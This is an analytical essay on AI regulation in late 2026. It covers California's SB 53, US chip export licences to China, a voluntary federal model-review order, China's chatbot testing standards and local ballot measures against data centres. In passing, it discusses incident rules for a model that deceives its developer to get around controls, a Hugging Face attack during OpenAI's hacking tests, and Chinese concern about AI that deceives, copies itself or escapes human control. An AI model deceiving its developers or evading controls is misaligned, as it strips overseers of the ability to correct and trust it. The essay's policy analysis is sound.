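Unlike SB 53, the accord calls for outside auditors. But each company picks its own auditor, no government official reviews the auditor's work, and the government can't fine a company that does nothing. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said the companies were in effect asking to be trusted and left unregulated. Amodei was more positive and noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

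The accord shows why it matters which kind of capture critics have in mind.

| Measure | Could it shut out smaller rivals? | Could large developers comply without becoming safer? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, because it binds nobody | Yes, easily |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Hardly, because of the exemptions | Yes, by writing an undemanding framework |
| SB 813 as introduced | Possibly, because protection from lawsuits is worth more to rich companies | Yes, if the certifier is lenient |
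| Amodei's November proposals | Possibly, if they reach small developers or approval is slow | Less easily, because an agency could block a model |

A company can profit from a rule that shuts out competitors or from one that is too weak, but the remedies differ. Exempting small developers helps keep them from being shut out, but it doesn't make a weak rule stronger. An agency with the power to block models would make the rule stronger, though it may also shut out more competitors. Critics who object to both problems, as Sacks did when he objected to a cartel and to the evaluators' lack of independence, would need a law with tough, well-paid public inspectors and a threshold high enough to exempt small developers.

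A company can also get weak regulation by choosing its regulator. The Los Angeles Times recalled that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress in 2022 to have an underfunded agency oversee his industry, rather than a better-funded one that distrusted cryptocurrency. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, the main AI regulator, and Amodei named the same body in his November essay. The center has relevant expertise, but many AI companies belong to a consortium run by its parent institute. Its budget and hiring rules may be better evidence of whether the companies expect a strict regulator than anything in their essays.

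### The first year of SB 53

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. SB 53's clearest result is that large developers have had to publish safety frameworks. Much of that would have happened anyway, since sixteen AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The law's main addition is that a developer can no longer quietly abandon its framework or publish one and ignore it.

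An early dispute tested that addition in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Both readings were possible because OpenAI had written the rule itself. A regulator with the power to reject vague frameworks could fix this, but SB 53 gives nobody that power.

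The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in incident reporting. OpenAI reported it to the European Union's AI Office and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute also cited assessments that US state laws may be badly suited to such events. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack hurt nobody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applied.

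California could require reports of near misses like this one by amending one definition, at almost no cost to small developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on that amendment would be better evidence of their motives than their support for the original law, because they have had more such incidents to report than their smaller rivals.

The fines are too small to change much by themselves. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of sales. The damage to a developer's reputation could be far greater, but only if violations become public. From January 2027, California's emergency services office has to publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. If a summary lists few incidents, the companies may have had a safe year, or the definition of an incident may have left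 out most of their near misses.

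## AI rules made for national power, revenue or political control

Companies tried to influence the legislators who wrote the state safety laws. With some other AI rules, the government that writes the rule expects to gain from it. The United States restricts chip sales to stay ahead of China, and it has sought a share of the revenue from the sales it allows. Its voluntary review of new AI models gives federal agencies early access to them. China tests chatbots partly to control what people read. Officials have stated most of these motives openly, but it is harder to tell how much the rules changed when the motives did.

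### Chip controls and safety

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the machines that make them. A BIS notice said the aim was to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, slowed the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to get below the first threshold. BIS closed that gap in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

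Controls with a military aim could still make AI safer. If they slow Chinese developers, American ones can spend longer on testing without losing their lead. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argued that the American lead was large enough to allow time for safety rules. If chips are scarce, fewer developers may also be able to train a dangerous model.

The extra time helps only if someone uses it for safety. If American developers are four months ahead and the controls add another four, a law could require four months of testing and leave the original lead intact. Without such a law, developers may build the next model sooner. In May 2026 President Trump refused to sign an order on reviewing new models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The newsletter had treated the lead as a reason the country could accept safety rules,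 but Trump treated it as something to protect from them.

The controls could also make AI more dangerous. China may race harder to catch up, or refuse to negotiate about safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. The newsletter acknowledged that controls might encourage China to build a chip industry that needs nothing from the United States. The United States would then lose a way to enforce any future safety agreement. It is hard to know how much the controls add to this risk, because China had already adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in chipmaking.

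One export rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, addressed AI misuse more directly. It aimed to keep advanced models away from malicious actors, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers needed to run a trained model) of the largest closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported that the Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. The administration kept the older limits on selling chips to China.

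### Putting a price on permission

In the summer of 2025 the administration began easing export controls in exchange for trade concessions and revenue. It lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar chip from AMD, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that these terms might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a statute that forbids the Bureau of Industry and Security to charge fees for export licences.

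In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time the government would take 25%.

A revenue share gives the government a reason to approve sales. At a 25% share, refusing a $1 billion sale costs the treasury $250 million. Approval is therefore weaker evidence that officials consider the sale safe, much as players in Xiao's experiment learned less from a fine when the enforcer kept the money.

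Revenue was probably a small part of the motive, though. Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The government's 25% share of that would be $600 million, while federal revenue exceeds $5 trillion a year. Trump also said the sales would support jobs and manufacturing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described another aim, to reduce China's incentive to develop its own chips.

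The text of the controls changed in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer start from a presumption that they will refuse a licence for the H200 and comparable chips. They decide case by case if the exporter meets several conditions, including these:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers.
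- Total shipments of the product to China must not exceed half of its shipments to American users.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States.

The first condition protects American customers' supply. The second limits how much computing power China can buy, but the limit rises with American sales. If Nvidia shipped two million H200s to American users, it could ship one million to China.

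Business Today reported that the rule requires the 25% payment, but BIS did not list a payment among the conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, the government would collect a 25% import duty when the chips entered the United States for inspection. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted a parallel tariff increase on chips defined by the same performance thresholds.

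The export rule makes this duty possible without mentioning it. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States to qualify. Taxing them on arrival also avoids an explicit export tax. Routing the chips this way has a plausible security purpose, since the laboratory can check that they are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The text is therefore consistent with both a security motive and a revenue motive, but someone who read only the export rule would not learn about the revenue.

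### Who received licences

The rule left approval to officials, so the licences they granted show what it allowed better than its text does. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The buyers included four companies that are now on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to China's military.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon list at the time? |
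|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | No, relisted in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | No, relisted in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | No, relisted in June 2026 |

In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies designated as military firms. That percentage includes three companies that were on the Pentagon's later list but not on the one in force when officials approved the sale. Only Tencent, which accounted for about 17% of the chips, was on the list at that time. But the Pentagon had briefly listed the other three in February, so Commerce had some warning.

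The administration limited chip sales even though larger sales would have brought in more money. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, a number that recurs in the records described by Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). For example, Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips to Tencent, and AMD could sell a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. This suggests that officials capped what each supplier could sell to each buyer. Such a cap limits total sales but doesn't distinguish buyers with military customers from those without.

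China also received fewer chips than the licences allowed. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and a Commerce official said in July that very few had. Sales then grew, but by late November Nvidia had stopped all H200 shipments to China.

Voters saw none of these records before the midterm elections. Two senior Democrats demanded licensing information in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, 2025). The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published the records on November 19, 2026, 16 days after the election. In the political agency model, officials who expect such a delay have less to fear from voters.

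### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had limited exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China since October 2023, but did not say whether the limit covered rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

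In mid-November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, roughly 200 times as many. Buying and renting both require a licence, so the two rules are consistent as written. Whether they limit China's computing power depends on how readily officials grant licences.

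The interim rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. That exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, though American officials can also supervise the American companies more easily. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the data-centre rule too. These systems seem unlikely to pose a military risk, but someone has to check that the chips are not used for anything else.

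BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier because of a scandal described below, but his resignation probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The rule came with a 132-page document, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) called it long-awaited.

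BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Officials allowed them in 2025 and declared them illegal in 2026, though the rule's words "for an entity" had not changed. A court may reject the new reading, because BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access.

### Congress after the Nvidia controversy

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped China get restricted chips. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

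The controversy drew attention to enforcement. The Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors could mean officials took the case more seriously. But BIS didn't put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until November 23, after weeks of publicity.

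Many members of Congress already wanted stricter limits before the scandal. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's chip bill, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). A revised version in November would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip limits to the annual defence bill, which was still pending at the start of December.

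Members of Congress who vote to ban chip sales to China may want to look tough on China or embarrass the president. Whatever their motives, the law would bind officials who might otherwise trade access to chips for revenue or magnets. Its permanence could also be a disadvantage, because if the United States and China later negotiated a safety agreement, the president would need Congress's help to offer chips in return.

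### The June 2026 order

Security fears also led the administration to review American AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company released it only to selected partners. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reported that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model.

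The White House planned a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21 but cancelled it at the last moment. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributed the cancellation to pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The draft had given the government up to 90 days of access to a model, and Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reported that companies had wanted 14. The final order allows 30, almost four-fifths of the way from the draft's limit to the companies' figure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) noted one other significant change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

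The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
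3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses.

The order thus serves both national power and safety. A bank that repairs its software before criminals get a powerful model is safer, whatever the president's reasons. The NSA also gains early knowledge of tools it could use in its spying. This could create a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may not want every weakness repaired.

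The deadline for the classified test was August 1, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn which models the NSA has examined or whether developers fixed what it found. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. In *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), Jones Walker expected the new Congress to examine the voluntary reviews, which could make more information public.

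### What a voluntary review leaves out

Developers can decline to take part, and those that expect a bad result are the most likely to do so. The order also expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. The FRONTIER Act would go much further. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

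The power to stop internal use matters because some dangers arise before release. A review in the month before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. The government's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies may still feel pressure to join. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the order is voluntary in form but builds substantial institutions, including the NSA's tests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic makes that worry reasonable. A company that expects officials to use its test results against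 it has less reason to submit its most worrying model for testing.

A later president could also revoke the 2026 order quickly. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The 2026 order restored part of what he had removed, but without requiring companies to share results.

### How China tests chatbots

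China has had compulsory rules for public chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Measures forbid content that threatens state power or national unity and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban discrimination and protect privacy. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the regulator's filing process.

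A technical document that a government standards committee issued in 2024 sets out how companies should test their services:

1. Staff check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, the model must answer at least 90% acceptably.
3. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
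4. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

The last requirement shows that officials want the model to give an approved answer on political questions, not merely stay silent. The 31 risks include subversion and separatism, but also discrimination, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers.

Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, found that Chinese policy presents algorithms mainly as a risk to stability, whereas American policy reflects a worry about falling behind in innovation. They also found that China, the United States and the European Union had all begun to soften their rules in favour of innovation. China's generative AI Measures had already softened before they took effect. The first draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final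 version called for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted research systems and others that companies don't offer to the public.

The regulator's rules on human-like AI cover services that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a person take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a child used an AI companion. Services with more than a million registered users would have needed a security assessment. The draft also repeated the ban on content that threatens national security.

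These duties could protect a lonely teenager even if officials care mostly about social stability. They also require a company to monitor users' conversations for signs of distress or dependence. A government could use the same monitoring to find dissidents, so protecting users this way may greatly reduce their privacy.

### Can tests of speech become tests of danger?

Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that controlling information was a central goal of the rules. But he also thought that later rules with other aims could build on them, because officials were learning how AI systems work and creating reusable tools such as the algorithm registry. A regulator that already receives test results before a chatbot launches would not need a new institution to ask for tests on biological weapons.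 California's and New York's safety laws did not give officials comparable power over releases.

The existing tests would need to change considerably, though. A 95% refusal rate may be enough for a censor, who can punish a user or delete a post afterwards, but it offers much less protection against someone who keeps trying to get instructions for a weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Refusal rates also don't measure what an open-weight model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

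Officials know about the more serious dangers. The 2024 testing document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A government framework from September 2025 also discussed the loss of human control over AI, but did not make tests for it compulsory. Developers can therefore pass the compulsory tests without measuring the capabilities that worry safety researchers most.

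In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, argued that China's AI rules look strict but that officials apply them leniently to help the industry grow, and that this leniency could allow serious accidents. If she is right, adding tests for dangerous capabilities would not be enough, because officials who want Chinese companies to catch up might approve a model that failed.

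Information control can also hide the evidence that safety rules depend on. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer who discovers that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's controls might fear similar treatment. The regulator could reduce that fear by protecting people who report AI accidents, but it would then have to accept some of the bad news that its other rules suppress.

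## Voters' own interests and AI policy: data centres and state laws

Residents and state officials can also gain from AI rules, though their interests are usually more local than a lead over China. A family that opposes a data centre may want lower electricity bills or a quiet street. But developers train and run their models in data centres, so residents might slow AI down if they block enough new sites. State officials helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws partly because it threatened their own powers.

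### The November 2026 measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, for the election website Ballotpedia, that voters chose to limit or oppose data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. Ohio had 21 measures, Illinois seven, Maine four, Kansas three, and six other states one each.

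| What the measures did | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban most or only large data centres | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone land or support plans for a particular site | 6 | Rejected |
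| Require extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row, is the only place where the industry's side won. Many of the partial bans apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts at peak, so they exempt ordinary data centres but not the huge ones that train and run leading AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) noted that critics doubt whether this threshold has a clear technical basis.

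In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) counts 28 measures where a yes vote restricted data centres and 13 where it allowed or supported them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 of the other measures, so they weren't simply rejecting whatever was on the ballot. The margins were usually wide. In Ohio, support for restrictions ranged from 53% in Sprigg Township to 87% in Perry (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

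These places don't represent the country, however. In an earlier Ballotpedia count that Montminy cited, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. A statewide Ohio poll reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, a smaller majority than in most of the towns that voted.

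Voters also punished officials. In Piqua, Ohio, they recalled three city commissioners after the commission approved a data centre for Meta by an emergency vote, skipping the usual three readings. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. In terms of the political agency model, residents can easily see that their officials have approved a data centre but would struggle to notice that a governor had neglected AI audits.

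### What voters wanted

WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, said people in several Ohio communities feared higher electricity bills, while others objected to noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) adds the amount of land data centres use to these concerns. Neither account of the local votes mentions fear of advanced AI.

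Some residents might accept a data centre on better terms. Perry's measure, for instance, requires developers that want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises of jobs and tax revenue. But offers of money don't always persuade voters. Trenton's government said data centres would pay for a one-year break from the city's general fund property tax, a 30% discount on YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for local schools, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). Four-fifths of voters still approved a 25-megawatt limit, which blocked the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site.

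### Why the counts differ

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a rival tracker, includes both ballot measures about data centres and voter-approval rules written to stop a data centre. Before the election, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reported the tracker's count as 44. The count was 45 the morning after the election, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

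Most of the gap seems to come from Maine. Common Dreams listed eight Maine towns with measures, while Ballotpedia counted four. Adding the other four to Ballotpedia's 41 gives 45, though the match could be partly luck, because Engadget reported 20 votes in Ohio and Ballotpedia reported 21.

Other differences come from what people count. Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities because Wilmington voted on four parcels of land. The figure of 47 in two reports refers to different counts. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, added the six measures decided earlier in the year to Ballotpedia's 41, and noted that four more votes were due in December. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gave 47 as the number on ballots nationwide when two results were still undecided. These differences don't change the outcome,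 because Harwood is the only exception in every count.

### Tracing the 2.3 and 38 gigawatts

Before the election, people already disagreed about whether local opposition was slowing data centre construction. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, according to a University of Florida article. But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reported delays to only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected in 2027.

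Both gigawatt figures come from a post on X by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its analysts, helped by AI agents, compared the restrictions in force with the records of thousands of projects. Local moratoria covered about 20 gigawatts but had delayed only about 1.5, and a statewide pause in New York added 0.8. Most moratoria stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have permits. Michigan had 45 moratoria but almost no planned capacity in the places they covered.

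The figures changed slightly as others repeated them. After the election, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that 38 gigawatts would come online "by 2027", but SemiAnalysis had forecast that amount for 2027 alone. The 2.3-gigawatt figure dates from September, so it does not measure the effect of the November votes. It also leaves out a pause on permits in Texas.

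Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis measured different things. If a developer loses one site and builds at another, a project has been blocked, but the country may end up with the same capacity at almost the same time. SemiAnalysis counted a delay only if a restriction changed a project's opening date. If a site is waiting for equipment anyway, a six-month pause may not delay its opening.

It is also hard to convert the $130 billion into gigawatts with much confidence. Reports put Meta's Piqua site at $1 billion for up to 1.4 gigawatts. Another project of nearly $1 billion, in Upper Sandusky, involved a gas plant of only 0.15 gigawatts and left the data centre to a future buyer.

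The 38-gigawatt figure is disputed. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026), the data firm SynMax expected only 20-odd gigawatts in 2027, in the low 20s, because developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 of the 37 gigawatts that another firm had forecast. A typical project takes about 18 months after land clearing begins. SemiAnalysis had earlier criticised a similarly low estimate for 2026, arguing that its source had missed many sites under construction. The two forecasts for 2027 differ by about 15 gigawatts, several times the capacity delay that SemiAnalysis blamed on moratoria. Business Report named access to electricity as the biggest obstacle.

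### What the election could delay

After the election, Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* found that 41% of planned capacity was in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, wrote that nearly two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. Both figures measure the capacity politicians could affect, which is far more than they are likely to delay.

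Texas matters most. The outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data-centre permits, and it resumed its reviews on November 17. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, has promised a new pause until the legislature passes protections. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimated the delays that would follow:

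| What happens next | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| Texas has no new pause | About 1 gigawatt nationwide |
| Texas pauses permits until September 2027 | 1.5 to 3 gigawatts |
| The pauses last another year | More than 10 gigawatts |

In the last case, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Rystad Energy expects 121 gigawatts of new capacity over the four years from 2027, or about 30 a year, so the 7-gigawatt shortfall equals roughly three months of growth. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

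Rules on electricity contracts may matter more. Virginia will require new data centres to commit to 14-year electricity contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. A developer planning a one-gigawatt site might therefore have to put up $1.5 billion before it knew whether it would use the power. Rystad Energy thought such rules would mainly stop speculative projects, which it had already left out of its forecast.

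Individual projects face more uncertainty. State law may give a project "vested rights", which let it continue under the rules that applied when it began. In Trenton, the property company Prologis is already preparing a 250-megawatt site and says the vote does not affect it. Nick Owens, a lawyer who helped with the Ohio campaigns, replied in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* that the company had done only site work and that Ohio courts had not settled when vested rights begin. Urbana's residents could end up paying for their ban, because a developer has sued the city over earlier restrictions and WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reported that the city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the suit.

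### Relocation and existing capacity

A blocked project can move. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* said that projects might shift to other states. A new site needs its own land and power, but the company is still delayed for less time than the original site. A project can also avoid a moratorium without moving. In Texas, the city of Brownsville removed the land for a planned SpaceX data centre from its limits, which put the site outside the reach of the city's own moratorium.

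A developer can also use data centres that already exist. Suppose it needs three gigawatts for its next model and a pause on construction leaves it one short. If it rents that gigawatt from another owner for 20% more, it can still finish the model on time, while a smaller company that can't match the price has to wait. A short pause could delay the companies least likely to build the most dangerous models. If the pause lasted years, existing capacity would run short and even the richest developers would have to slow down.

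In the meantime, owners of existing data centres face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. That gives them the same motive as Yandle's bootleggers to support the bans, although the reports on these measures don't show any of them doing so. In Trenton, Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped fund the campaign against the limit.

By late 2026, the evidence suggested that local opposition had made data centres more expensive and moved some of them elsewhere, but had not slowed leading AI developers much. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argued that slower construction will not stop demand for computing power.

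### The case for an alliance

Some people who fear advanced AI want to join the opposition to data centres anyway, mainly for political leverage, because few voters follow AI audits but many will turn out to stop a data centre. A large data centre is also hard to hide and takes years to build, so a government can more easily check whether a company has obeyed a ban on building one than how it trained a model.

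A pause could be traded for other rules. Suppose it would cost developers $2 billion, while compulsory outside audits would cost them $200 million. They would accept the audits to end the pause. On this view, a pause can be useful even if it doesn't slow AI, as long as developers expect it to be costly.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a trade of this kind for the whole country. Their bill would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment. Because the pause would be national, developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. To discourage them from moving abroad, the bill would restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections.

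The November results give the alliance's supporters some encouragement. Curi reported that candidates who favour AI safety rules won or were about to win seats in Congress, among them Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives for preparing bunkers while they warn that their own work might cause human extinction. Anger about data centres may have brought that argument to more people than safety researchers had reached on their own.

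### The case against

Andy Masley, a writer known for checking claims about AI's environmental effects, has criticised such an alliance. He has argued that popular claims about AI's water use are badly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with farming and other industries. Safety advocates ask the public to believe warnings about disasters that have not happened yet. If they repeat a false claim about water, people who discover the error have a reason to distrust the warnings too.

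An ally could answer that some of voters' complaints are true. A large site can strain a small town's water supply even if data centres use little water nationally, and its neighbours can hear the cooling fans. Worry about electricity bills also has some basis in Ohio, where the regional grid's independent monitor has attributed billions of dollars in costs to demand from data centres. Safety groups could support only the true complaints. But they don't write the coalition's leaflets, and correcting their allies in public might end the alliance.

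Critics also worry about making AI safety partisan. A Republican who might have supported testing models for biological weapons could be reluctant to join a cause identified with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known figures on the American left. Supporters can reply that opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Ohio has voted for Trump three times, yet every community there with a measure sided against the industry, and Texas's first pause came from a Republican governor. Local opposition is bipartisan, but the candidates who used it to win the most prominent races in November were Democrats, while Trump said that communities rejecting data centres would become "backwards and poor".

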